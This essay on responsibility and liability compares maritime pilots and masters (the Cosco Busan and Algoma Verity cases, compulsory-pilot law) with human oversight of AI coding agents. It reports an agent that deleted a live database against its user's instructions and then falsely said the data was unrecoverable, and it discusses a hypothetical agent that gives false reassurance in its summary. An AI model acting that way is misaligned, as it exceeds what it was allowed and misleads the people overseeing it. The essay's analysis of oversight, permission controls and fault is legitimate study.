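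The master's right to displace the pilot is less clear. The pilot had over 25 years' experience on the river, tested negative for alcohol and drugs, had slept well and was not using his phone. So only an unforeseen danger or great necessity could have justified displacing him, and after one grounding a master could plausibly have argued either. By Choate's standard, though, the master may have done his whole duty after the first grounding just by giving the warnings. La Bretagne's pilot had also told his master that the ship would come round.

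### When taking over is worth it

An overseer deciding whether to take over has to compare two risks. Let L be the loss if there is an accident. Let q be the probability of an accident if the pilot or agent keeps control, and r the probability if the overseer takes over, including the chance that the overseer makes things worse. Let C be the loss from the takeover itself, such as delay and interrupted work.

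Leaving things alone has an expected cost of qL, and taking over has an expected cost of rL + C. The overseer should therefore take over when

(q − r)L > C.

Hand later used a similar comparison as a test of negligence in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), asking whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The comparison that includes r, unlike Banik and Hovakimyan's switching rule, accounts for an overseer who performs badly after taking over.

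The overseer must also act in time. The deadline is the moment of expected harm minus the time needed to understand the situation, transfer control and let a new order take effect. The Algoma Verity's master was already on the bridge and knew where the ship was, so he would have had to allow for little more than the ship's response time. If the ship needed three minutes to stop or turn clear, his deadline was about 18:25, just as he was starting his second series of warnings.

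The following table applies the rule to the Algoma Verity. The loss is the NTSB's damage estimate of $6.6 million, but the takeover cost of $100,000 and all the probabilities are invented.

| Moment | Risk under the pilot (q) | Risk under the master (r) | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit of taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:58, outside the channel again | 5% | 6% | −$66,000 | −$166,000 |
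| 18:19, about to move off | 40% | 10% | $1,980,000 | $1,880,000 |
| 18:25, warnings begin again | 60% | 35% | $1,650,000 | $1,550,000 |
| 18:26:59, buoy warning | 95% | 90% | $330,000 | $230,000 |
| 18:28:12, rushing air | 100% | 100% | $0 | −$100,000 |

The benefit of taking over is the difference between the risk of an accident if the overseer steps in and the risk if they don't. That difference is largest before the ship moves off and then shrinks, even as the danger grows. An overseer who waits to be certain of an accident will usually step in too late.

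With these numbers, a gap of just over 1.5 percentage points would justify a takeover. The courts' high bar can be reconciled with this small gap because worried masters are often mistaken. Suppose the pilot is making a serious mistake in only one of every ten cases that alarm a master, and the risk of an accident is 90% if the pilot is mistaken and 1% if not. Averaged over all ten alarms, q is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10%. If a master who takes over in unfamiliar waters has an accident 20% of the time, taking over at every alarm would double the number of accidents.

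Asking the pilot to explain can change this result. Suppose that a pilot who is right gives a convincing answer nine times out of ten, and a pilot who is mistaken does so only twice out of ten. After an unconvincing answer, the probability that the pilot is mistaken rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

The risk of leaving the pilot in control is now about 43%, compared with 20% if the master takes over, so taking over is worthwhile if the potential loss is large enough. Before the question, which takes only a few seconds, it was not. This is a reason to set a low bar for speaking and a high one for taking over, which is roughly what the Coast Guard and the courts have together done.

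The master can also check an answer against what happens next. At 18:25:02 the pilot said the ship was coming back into the channel. Its heading hardly changed over the next minute, so the same answer should have been much less convincing the second time.

### Stopping an agent and taking over its work

An overseer can often pause an AI agent with almost no harm, whereas a pilot cannot stop a loaded ship mid-river while the master thinks. Pausing also creates less risk of double authority, provided no command is still running in the background. Taking over the work is riskier, because an overseer who has not followed it may do worse than the agent. Overseers should therefore pause an agent readily but be slower to take over its work. The main exception is a task that is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a live service between servers.

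Users mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than stopping a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

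A falling rate of intervention is also hard to interpret, since the agent may have improved or its overseers may have stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so inattention probably doesn't fully explain the fall. But Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and the figures don't measure how often somebody should have stepped in but didn't.

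Many users have given up the chance to refuse individual actions. In Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either done this or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Their choice is understandable, because they would otherwise have to approve many harmless requests. But they can then step in only if they notice a problem while the agent is working.

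Automatic checks can fill part of this gap. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier was better than constant approval requests, but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Limiting access reduces L in the takeover rule instead of relying on someone to act before the deadline. It is better for fast actions, because an agent can delete a table before anyone finishes reading the warning.

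Some engineers decide in advance how closely they need to watch. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto. Kunsman normally lets Claude Code run in its automatic mode, but he goes back to verifying each call by hand when it works on systems that customers depend on. He weighs the time he saves against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and "how catastrophic that would be", which is close to the takeover rule in words. The article is promotional material from Anthropic, so Kunsman may be more careful than most users.

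### When the agent should object

After a person has taken over, the agent is in roughly the position of an officer of the watch whose captain has taken over. It no longer directs the work, but it may have detected a danger that no one else has noticed. Since the agent has no legal duties, a duty to warn would belong to the developer, who can build the warning in, or the deployer, who can insist on it.

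An agent should warn the person when it has information that could change the result and the person has shown no sign of knowing it. Such a warning interferes no more than the suggestions Lushington allowed in *The Lochlibo*. Agents already stop to consult people during their own work. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. These figures also don't measure how well an agent warns someone who has taken over its work.

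Too many warnings would have the same effect as too many approval requests. A sensible compromise is for the agent to mention ordinary risks in passing and pause only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible. If that is about right, the agent would pause about once every 125 actions.

During a pause, the agent should say what the command will do and hold it until the person confirms. Suppose each lost record in the database case costs the company $10, so losing 60,000 costs $600,000. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the records were really missing, the expected loss would be $6,000, far more than a few minutes of the engineer's time costs. But if the engineer is cutting off an intruder who is copying customer data, waiting could do more harm than acting, so the agent should give its warning and carry out the order immediately.

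Refusal should be rarer, and the deployer should decide in advance what it covers. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and a company can add its own. A person can still go ahead by leaving automatic mode or running the command themselves.

An agent that doubts its overseer should hold the action, if it safely can, and alert somebody else at the deployer, much as an officer of the watch would call the master. It should not take control back, even if the overseer is exhausted or is an intruder with a stolen password, either of which would be comparable to a drunk pilot. To justify taking over, the agent would have to estimate q and r itself, and r would be its own chance of making a mistake. If it were wrong and could lock people out, nobody could correct it.

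In the database case, when the engineer went to run the queue, the agent should have held the release and given the warning that belonged at the top of its summary. The engineer might still have gone ahead, but would have known what was about to happen.

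## Fault: when the overseer is to blame

Fault is a failure to act with the care one's role required. An engineer who releases the queue after a clear warning is plainly at fault for the lost records, but the question is harder if there was no warning. A helmsman who correctly carries out a bad order helps cause the grounding but is not at fault. A party can also be liable without being at fault.

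Accident investigators leave blame and liability to the courts, as the NTSB did after the Algoma Verity grounding. Under the federal rule in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, NTSB investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties". One reason for this separation is that witnesses have good reason to say little if they expect an inquiry to decide who pays. Investigators are also trying to prevent the next accident, and the cause that is easiest to remove may not be anybody's fault. But causes and blame are difficult to keep separate, especially when prosecutors are investigating the same accident.

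### The Cosco Busan

The container ship Cosco Busan was due to leave Oakland for South Korea on the morning of 7 November 2007. The NTSB's *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009) describes fog so thick that people on the bridge could not always see the bow. The pilot had 26 years' experience in San Francisco Bay, while the master had never taken a ship out of it. Local guidance recommended that ships stay at the dock when visibility was under half a nautical mile, and traffic controllers had told the pilot it was a quarter of a mile at best. The pilots of six other large ships decided to wait, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prison Sentence for Cosco Busan pilot*.

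The third officer ticked boxes on a form to show that the master and the pilot had agreed on the passage plan, the weather and the use of a tug, and the master signed it. The ship's voyage recorder, which picked up speech on the bridge, captured no such discussion. The pilot signed for the ship's pilot card but wrote "rec'd only" beside his name. He handed the master a card of his own and expected the master to raise any questions. The master told investigators that the pilot had a "cold face" and that he had not wanted to make the pilot feel unwelcome. As the ship left at about eight o'clock, a crew member said in Mandarin that American ships would not be under way in such conditions.

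The pilot meant to pass through the 2,200-foot gap between the Delta and Echo towers of the Bay Bridge. At about 08:22 he asked the master what the red triangles on the electronic chart meant. They marked buoys on either side of the Delta tower. The master replied, "This is on bridge." The master later said he had been guessing and had not realised the question was serious. The pilot told investigators that the radar picture then became distorted, so he relied on the electronic chart and steered for the triangles. Investigators found that the radar had been working.

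About three minutes before the collision, a Coast Guard traffic controller told the pilot by radio that the ship's heading was 235 degrees, which was actually its direction of travel. The ship was pointing at 262 degrees, and the pilot said he was steering 280. The controller asked whether he still intended to use the gap. The pilot asked the master whether the spot on the chart was the centre of the bridge, the master said yes, and the pilot told the controller that his plan had not changed. The controllers could see that the ship would pass dangerously close to the tower, but they thought the pilot had the situation under control and said nothing more. The lookout on the bow reported the tower at 08:29, and a minute later the ship struck the tower's protective fender.

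Nobody was hurt, but about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil leaked into the bay. The oil contaminated 26 miles of shoreline and killed more than 2,500 birds, and the clean-up cost over $70 million.

### What lay behind the errors

An experienced pilot should not have needed help with a standard chart of his home waters. The NTSB concluded that his prescription medicines had impaired his thinking. At least six of them could do so, including opioid painkillers and anxiety drugs, and one doctor, who knew he was a pilot, had prescribed almost all of them. Drug and alcohol tests after the accident were negative, so the finding rests on his prescription records and the errors themselves. That inference is plausible, but less certain than the finding that he and the master never discussed the route.

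The pilot had not told the Coast Guard about all his conditions and medicines, but he had disclosed enough to prompt a closer look. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2009) to the Coast Guard, no qualified physician there had ever reviewed his medical forms. After the accident, the Coast Guard reviewed the latest form and found him unfit to keep his licence based on that information alone.

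Fleet Management, the Hong Kong company that supplied the crew, had put an almost entirely new crew on the ship two weeks earlier. They had to learn how the ship worked, and what the company expected, while they were running it. In a *Safety Recommendation* (2009) to the company, the NTSB noted that the safety manual was only in English, although the crew's working language was Mandarin. Nobody had written the required passage plan for the departure. The master did not use the electronic chart function that would have identified the triangles, perhaps because he had not had the training or time to learn it.

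Hardly any of these failures would have caused the accident on its own. The pilot could have seen the tower in clear weather, and the master could have noticed the ship leaving its route if the route had been marked on the chart.

### The inquiry and the court

The NTSB found a three-part probable cause and two contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the pilot and the company.

| Party | The NTSB's conclusion | Criminal outcome |
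|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Probable cause: impaired by medication, no proper exchange with the master | 10 months in prison |
| Master | Probable cause: no proper exchange with the pilot, ineffective oversight | Testified to the NTSB with immunity from prosecution |
| Fleet Management | Contributing factor: inadequate training of the crew | $10 million |
| Coast Guard, medical checks | Contributing factor: inadequate oversight of the pilot's health | Not a defendant |
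| Coast Guard, traffic control | Gave a wrong heading and no clear warning, but not named in the probable cause | Not a defendant |

The pilot, John Cota, pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, negligently discharging oil and killing protected birds. His plea agreement allowed for two to ten months in prison, and Judge Susan Illston gave him ten. His lawyer objected that the government had held him "solely responsible for the acts of many and the errors of many", as ABC13's *Cosco Busan pilot sentenced to 10 months* reported. Illston agreed that others shared the blame, according to UPI (2009), but she later refused to shorten the sentence. NBC Bay Area's *Judge* quotes her view that his negligence was "precisely the type Congress intended to penalize".

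The inquiry and the court do not contradict each other. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed an offence, and other people's negligence does not excuse the defendant's own. The inquiry could list the Coast Guard's medical checks alongside the pilot's errors without deciding how much punishment either party deserved.

Fleet Management admitted that its negligence was a proximate cause of the spill, meaning one close enough to the harm to count in law. It also pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and making false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Firm Sentenced to Pay $10 Million* reports that, after the crash, supervisors on shore had the crew's missing passage plan forged with the master's knowledge, and an officer added positions to the official chart that nobody had recorded during the voyage. Because the $10 million was also punishment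 for the cover-up, it is a poor measure of the company's share of fault for the collision.

The prosecution made the causes harder to establish. The NTSB could not take sworn testimony from the master and two other officers until more than a year after the accident, when they had immunity. The criminal investigation also hampered an earlier report on the pilot's conduct, summarised in Marine Link's *COSCO BUSAN Pilot Actions* (2008), by making possible witnesses unavailable. A company that investigates an AI agent's error has a similar problem if it uses the same meeting to find out what happened and to decide whom to discipline, because the only person who knows that a check was skipped may be the engineer who skipped it.

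Even investigators who do not assign blame have to choose whom to name as a cause. NTSB board member Deborah Hersman voted against the report. She objected that including the master in the probable cause made him look as culpable as the pilot, and said that the board had blamed only pilots for several similar accidents. She would have listed the master as a contributing factor, along with the traffic controllers for failing to warn the pilot. Her colleagues believed that the master kept full responsibility for the ship's navigation. Although the disagreement was officially about causes, much of it was about how much care each person's role required.

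### Three conditions for an overseer's fault

An overseer's fault usually consists of failing to stop somebody else's mistake. One argument holds that this can be a fault only under three conditions:

1. The overseer could have noticed the danger.
2. The overseer had the authority to act.
3. There was time to act.

The argument is attractive because nobody can be blamed for failing to do the impossible. It fits Porter and colleagues' remote operator, who could not steer the crewless ship after the link dropped. But whether the three conditions are met depends on when they are tested, and people often lose the ability to prevent an accident because of their own earlier choices.

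**Noticing the danger.** The Cosco Busan's master could hardly have noticed that the ship was off its route, because he had not asked what the route was. That is a poor excuse, since finding out was part of his job. The pilot's confusion at 08:22 may also have been beyond his control by then, but he had chosen to sail in the fog and had withheld medical information that might have kept him off the ship. A better condition is that the overseer would have noticed the danger if they had taken the care their role required.

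A reasonable standard for overseers depends on what people are able to do. The lawyer Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws requiring human oversight of AI often assume a level of attention that people cannot sustain. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed for several minutes to monitor the engine instruments after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review research from several fields in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* and similarly conclude that passive monitoring jobs make people complacent and less aware of what is going on. Dissanayake's participants, for example, missed most of the silent defects despite trying to check. If most competent people would miss an error, missing it is weak evidence of fault.

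**Authority to act.** The master had the authority to keep the ship at the dock but did not believe he could use it. He told investigators that the port was open, the pilot was willing to sail, and he had never known a captain to overrule a pilot. The traffic controllers could also have legally held the ship in its berth, but the Coast Guard had given them no clear guidance on when to do so, and delaying a ship is expensive. Formal authority was not enough to make either the master or the controllers act. This reduces the controllers' fault more than the master's, because their employer had left their authority unclear, whereas commanding the ship is a basic part of a master's job.

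How much authority someone needs also depends on the action. Taking the conduct of a ship from its pilot requires strong grounds, but nobody needs special authority to say that the fog is too thick. The crew member who doubted the decision to sail could have told the master.

Counting the time to act only from the first sign of danger would excuse people who had plenty of time to prepare and did not use it. By the time of the radio call, there may have been too little time left. The NTSB could not determine whether a clearer warning would have prevented the collision, since the pilot might have responded by making things worse. But the pilot and the master had been on the bridge together for over an hour and a half before the ship left the dock, and a few minutes would have been enough to point out the gap on the chart.

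An overseer is at fault only if, at some point, they could reasonably have discovered the danger and had usable authority and enough time to act. These three conditions are not sufficient. La Bretagne's master noticed the danger and had some authority to intervene, but Choate found no fault because the master's role required only that he warn the pilot.

### Blaming the nearest person

People often ignore these conditions after an accident and blame whoever was closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for something they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral version protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary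 of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in business.

Htin applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Htin sees the driver's distraction as the predictable result of asking somebody to watch a system that nearly always works.

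The driver was at fault, because the driver could have turned the show off. It is hard to stay alert for hours with nothing to do, but it is easy not to stream television, and a rule that excused both would give overseers little reason to try. The driver's fault does not excuse the company, which chose to rely on one person's attention, and the driver may still be taking blame that belongs to others.

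The Cosco Busan case also shows that the person nearest to an accident is not always a scapegoat. Cota's lawyer made an argument much like Elish's, and he was right that many people had erred. But Cota chose to sail, was in charge of navigating the ship and could have asked the crew to check its position. Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, so it cannot by itself identify them. The three conditions help separate them from people who simply made a mistake.

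### Finding nobody to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible, and because the machine cannot be responsible itself, nobody is.

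The argument's weakest step is the one about prediction. To be at fault for an accident, people usually have to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact course of events. Anyone who gives software permission to delete a customer database can foresee that it may delete the wrong thing, even if nobody could have predicted that an agent would queue this particular deletion at this particular minute. Choosing those permissions is an ordinary human decision, made in advance with time to think.

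Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that there is no such gap, partly because the ways people hold each other responsible can adapt to new technology. This seems too optimistic. Some harm will occur even though the developer, the deployer and the overseer all took reasonable care, and then nobody is at fault. This was already true of ships and medicines, and the law can still compensate the victim without finding fault. Matthias's worry remains serious if agents make such cases much more common, because blame would then do less to encourage care.

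### Two disputed incidents

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. According to his public posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Some programmers replied that he should never have given an agent access to a live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead called the deletion unacceptable, apologised, and announced that the product would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

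Lemkin had noticed the general danger and instructed the agent against it. He could not stop the deletion in time because the agent did not ask first. If he was at fault, it was for relying on an instruction rather than on restricted permissions. That mistake is easier to excuse in a customer than in the developer, which sold the product to people with little programming experience and could have separated the databases from the start.

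Amazon took nearly the opposite position on the Kiro outage, which became public in February 2026, by blaming user error. Even if this is correct, it leaves open which user was at fault. The engineers who let Kiro make the changes may not have set its permissions or known how broad they were. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that blamed a person and cleared the product, the pattern Elish describes.

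### How much care is enough

The three conditions establish whether an overseer could have prevented a harm, but not how much effort the overseer owed. For negligence, American courts often use Learned Hand's formula from the Carroll Towing case. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, omitting the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

If a precaution only reduces the risk, its burden should be compared with the expected loss it would avoid. The case involved an absent overseer. A barge whose attendant had been away for 21 hours broke loose in a busy New York harbour and sank. Hand held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

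Htin argues that all three quantities become difficult to estimate when the overseer is supervising AI. A hospital may use an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see. Asking a doctor to verify the result then imposes a burden that "approaches infinity", so under the formula, omitting the check is not negligent. The probability is hard to estimate because companies may keep failures secret, and the loss may have no clear limit. Htin also warns of hindsight bias. When nobody can explain why a system failed, a court may assume that somebody was careless just because an accident happened.

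When one precaution is impossible, the formula still applies to others, which weakens the point about burden. The hospital could test the tool on past cases, order a second scan or restrict the tool to patients for whom a mistake would do less harm. An impossible burden therefore excuses the doctor but not necessarily the hospital.

Htin would replace an undefined burden with specific duties. Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around what people can do and train them for failures. In some cases they would deliberately slow the decision down, for example by having a judge write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. Developers would have to show that they had followed a recognised standard for managing risk, and both would have to monitor the system and report failures. These duties would protect overseers better than a vague demand for vigilance. But a court could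 be badly misled if it accepted the paperwork as proof of care. The Cosco Busan, for instance, had a signed checklist for a conversation that apparently never took place.

### The engineer's share

This example applies the formula to the database case, using invented numbers. As before, suppose releasing the queue after the mismatch carries a 1% chance of losing $600,000, an expected loss of $6,000. At the start of the job, the chance of such a loss is 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is $60. The engineer's time costs $100 an hour.

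| Precaution | Who would take it | Burden | Expected loss avoided | Is it due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the agent for all 40 minutes, catching 40% of errors | Engineer | $67 | $24 | No |
| Investigate for 20 minutes before releasing the queue | Engineer | $33 | Up to $6,000 | Yes |
| Require a second credential for permanent deletions, stopping 90% of such losses | Deployer | $5 a job | $54 | Yes |
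| Make the agent check the copy before queuing a deletion, preventing 90% of such losses | Developer | $0.50 a job | $54 | Yes |

On these figures, the engineer was at fault for releasing the queue after 90 seconds, but not for doing other work while the agent ran. Investigating for twenty minutes would have been worthwhile if the chance of losing the records was greater than about 1 in 18,000, and an unexplained mismatch between two copies of a customer database surely made the chance higher than that.

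The engineer's best defence is the two-line summary. The formula uses the probability that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time, not the one that became obvious later. If the agent wrote in the summary that the mismatch was a harmless formatting difference and that the queue was safe to release, the engineer might reasonably have put the risk below 1 in 18,000. Most of the fault would then lie with the developer, whose agent had given false reassurance. If the agent merely left the deletion out of the summary, the defence is weaker, because the engineer had approved the plan and could have spent a minute or two asking what was in the queue.

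The deployer's fault does not depend on the summary, because the deployer could have required the second credential before the job began. The deployer may also have made the engineer's precaution more expensive than the table shows. If it had also put the engineer in charge of an urgent repair to another system, spending 20 minutes on the mismatch might have cost thousands of dollars in damage elsewhere. The engineer's haste would then be easier to excuse, and the deployer would be at fault for giving one person both jobs at once.

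## Who pays when a pilot errs

Establishing who was at fault does not settle who pays. The engineer in the database case could hardly pay $600,000, and a pilot who sinks a ship would be even less able to cover the loss. Shipowners now bear most of the liability for pilots' mistakes, although for about a century English law excused them if a compulsory pilot alone was to blame.

### The owner who had no choice of pilot

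Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work. The traditional explanation comes from agency law, under which a person who acts through somebody else counts as having acted in person. Shipowners used the same reasoning to build the compulsory-pilot defence:

1. An owner answers for the crew because the owner chose them and can give them orders.
2. Where pilotage is compulsory, the owner does not freely choose the pilot, and the master has to let the pilot direct the ship.
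3. The pilot is therefore not the owner's servant or agent.
4. The owner is therefore not liable for damage that the pilot alone causes.

Lushington accepted this argument in *The Maria* (1839). *Liability for Compulsory Pilots* (Woggon 2009) quotes him as saying that the principle behind an employer's liability "wholly fails" when the law compels a man to employ somebody. The argument is valid, but it considers only whether it is fair to charge the owner. It leaves out fairness to the people whose ship the pilot sank, who did not choose him either.

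Parliament had already enacted a version of the defence in 1812. Under a later version, in the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (Irish Statute Book), an owner or master was not answerable "to any person whatever" for damage that a qualified pilot caused while in charge of a ship in waters where pilotage was compulsory.

English judges kept the defence narrow, and some were unhappy with it. The owner had to prove that the pilot was actually in charge and solely at fault, so the defence failed if the crew had contributed in any way. Lushington had worried that the owner might lose this protection if the master interfered, but the owner could also lose it if the master kept quiet. In *The Tactician* (1907), which Woonings discusses, the judge said that a master who sees what he believes is a pilot's error "is not entitled to fold his arms". The court held the master and the pilot equally responsible.

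When the defence succeeded, the injured party could claim only against the pilot, whose house and savings might not cover the loss of a ship and everything in it.

### The China: a claim against the ship

On 15 July 1863 the British steamship China, bound from New York to Liverpool, sank the brig Kentucky just outside Sandy Hook, at the approach to New York harbour. A licensed pilot was directing the China. The Kentucky's owners claimed against the ship, and the China's owners relied on the English defence. When the case, *The China*, came before the U.S. Supreme Court in its December 1868 term, nobody contested the facts. The crew had obeyed the pilot's orders, and the collision was caused entirely by his "gross and culpable mismanagement".

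The court first had to decide whether New York law compelled ships to take a pilot. A master could refuse, but then had to pay the full fee to the first pilot who had offered. Justice Swayne held that this was compulsion, reasoning that even a master threatened with a fine or prison could refuse and accept the penalty. Two other justices disagreed on this point but agreed with the result. The owners lost the case even though the court accepted that the law had forced the pilot on them.

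They lost because the claim was in rem, meaning against a thing. In such a claim the ship itself is the defendant, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claimant. A claim in personam is against a person, such as the owner or the pilot, who has to pay from his own assets. The agency argument explains why an owner should not be personally liable for somebody he did not choose, but it does not defeat a claim against the ship, which does not depend on whether the owner chose the pilot.

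Swayne traced claims of this kind to the commercial customs of the Middle Ages. Originally the ship itself was liable, and its owner could escape further claims by abandoning it to the creditors. A collision gave the injured party a maritime lien, a right over the ship at fault that remained even if someone else acquired the ship. The injured party still had to enforce the lien in court and could lose it by waiting too long.

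Calling a ship a wrongdoer is a legal fiction, so it needs a practical justification. Swayne's best justification was that a remedy against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", and that the worst losses would be the least likely to be compensated. He also pointed out that the owner benefits from the pilot's work and pays for it. His argument that the China had come voluntarily into a port with compulsory pilotage is weaker, because the Kentucky was heading for the same port.

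Another of Swayne's reasons looks wrong. He wrote that a master can displace a pilot at his discretion, as he can any of the ship's junior officers, but Swayne had just listed the few situations in which Lushington allowed a master to interfere at all. The decision does not depend on this point, since the lien would exist even if the master had no such power.

### Homer Ramsdell: a claim against the owner

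In 1892, the pilot of the steamship La Bretagne waited too long to stop, and the ship did more than $13,000 of damage to a New York pier. The pier's owner sued the French line that owned the ship. The lower courts found that the pilot alone was negligent. In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had compelled the ship to take the pilot, so the ship's owner did not have to pay.

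This claim was against the shipowner personally (in personam) and at common law, where the agency argument applies in full. Justice Gray relied on English judgments and on Joseph Story's treatise on agency, in which a pilot whom the law forces on a ship is not properly the servant of its master or owner. American courts had sometimes made owners pay for pilots' mistakes, but Gray found no case in which they had done so when the law compelled the owner to take the pilot. In Pennsylvania, for example, a master who refused a pilot owed only half the usual fee, and the state's courts thought this left him a choice. An owner's liability could therefore depend on a detail of local pilotage law unrelated to the accident.

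The pier company would have done better to sue the ship, but American admiralty courts, which heard claims in rem against ships, had no jurisdiction over damage on land, and a pier counted as land. *The China* and *Homer Ramsdell* are consistent because *The China* concerns a ship's liability under maritime law, while *Homer Ramsdell* concerns a shipowner's liability under common law. English courts had avoided this division by holding that a ship was liable only if its owner was.

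The difference hurt people who owned property on shore. If La Bretagne had hit a barge moored beside the pier, the barge's owner could have had the steamship seized, but the owner of the pier it did hit could seek compensation only from the pilot. That seems unjust, and in 1948 Congress extended admiralty jurisdiction to damage that ships do on land.

The distinction can still matter when the damage exceeds the value of the ship. *Compulsory Pilotage* (Manjezi, 1999) describes the combined rule as still in force in the United States, where the defence protects the owner in personam but not the ship in rem. Suppose a ship worth $5 million does $8 million of damage solely through a compulsory pilot's fault. The injured party can recover up to $5 million from the ship but cannot pursue the owner for the other $3 million. If the ship sinks, the injured party may have almost nothing to claim against.

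When an American shipowner hires a pilot voluntarily, as often happens for docking, the contract may decide who pays. Woonings describes a 2001 case in which a clause made the pilot the shipowner's "borrowed servant", so the owner could not recover from the pilot or his employer. In a 1994 case, by contrast, a shipyard could not recover from the ship's side for damage to its own dry dock, because the pilot was the shipyard's subcontractor.

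### How the defence ended elsewhere

Much of continental Europe regarded even a compulsory pilot as the master's adviser, so owners there had no such defence. Whether a collision victim received anything could depend on which country's law applied. The maritime nations agreed on a common rule at Brussels in 1910, and the official British text is in HM Stationery Office's *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913). A vessel solely at fault is liable for the damage, and vessels that are jointly at fault share it in proportion to their faults. Article 5 applies these rules to a pilot's fault "even when the pilot is carried by compulsion of law".

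At a 1907 conference on colonial shipping, the Australian minister Sir William Lyne used the old argument to object to an early draft of the convention. He maintained in his *Memorandum by Sir W. Lyne on the Brussels Draft Conventions* that an owner should not be liable for damage caused by a pilot whom the law required the master to take. The convention nevertheless entered into force on 1 March 1913 (i-law, *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law*, 1910). According to Manjezi, the United States signed but never ratified it.

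The convention covers only collisions between vessels, and only damage to the vessels and the people and things on board, so it would not have helped the owner of a damaged pier. Britain's Pilotage Act of 1913 went further by making the owner or master answerable for any loss or damage the ship caused, "in the same manner as he would if pilotage were not compulsory". The current provision, section 16 of the Pilotage Act 1987, is worded differently but, according to i-law, keeps the same rule.

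The following table shows whom an injured party can make pay when a compulsory pilot alone is at fault.

| Rule | Damage to another ship | Damage to a pier |
|---|---|---|
| England before the 1913 Act | The pilot | The pilot |
| United States, 1901 to 1948 | The ship (in rem) or the pilot | The pilot |
| 1910 Convention | The ship at fault | Not covered |
| Britain since the 1913 Act took effect | The owner or master, or the pilot up to a cap | The owner or master, or the pilot up to a cap |

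The British rule also covers damage to the owner's own ship. In October 1941 the Towerfield ran aground under a compulsory pilot while approaching an English harbour, damaging itself and the harbour works. The pilot had been negligent, and so had the harbour authority, which had failed to find out the state of the channel and tell him. The owner and the authority each claimed against the other. The House of Lords held in 1950 that "answerable" covered the ship's own damage as well as other people's, so the owner had to bear both. Woggon thinks the owner would do better today, because a court could reduce the award to a harbour authority that was partly at fault.

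### Caps on what a pilot pays

British pilots remained liable for their own negligence, but only for a token amount. The *Pilotage Act 1987* limits it to £1,000 plus the pilotage charges for the voyage. The previous limit was £100 plus the charges, and Ireland's *Harbours Act, 1996* set a similar limit for pilots who had given a bond. When Woonings compared the laws in 2010, the limit was $1,000 in Canada and $200 plus the pilotage charge in Victoria and Western Australia, while pilots in other Australian states owed nothing.

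These protections have conditions. Woonings calls the exclusion of liability in Australia's federal law absolute, but the text that Woggon reproduces protects a pilot only for things done in good faith and in the course of duty. In Britain, the cap applies only to an authorised pilot. According to a lawyer's advice in Pilotmag's *legal opinion piloting oversize vessels*, a pilot who takes on a ship larger than his authorisation allows loses the cap and risks "unlimited (and probably enormous)" damages, though this is an opinion and not a court judgment.

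### Why the pilot's employer does not pay

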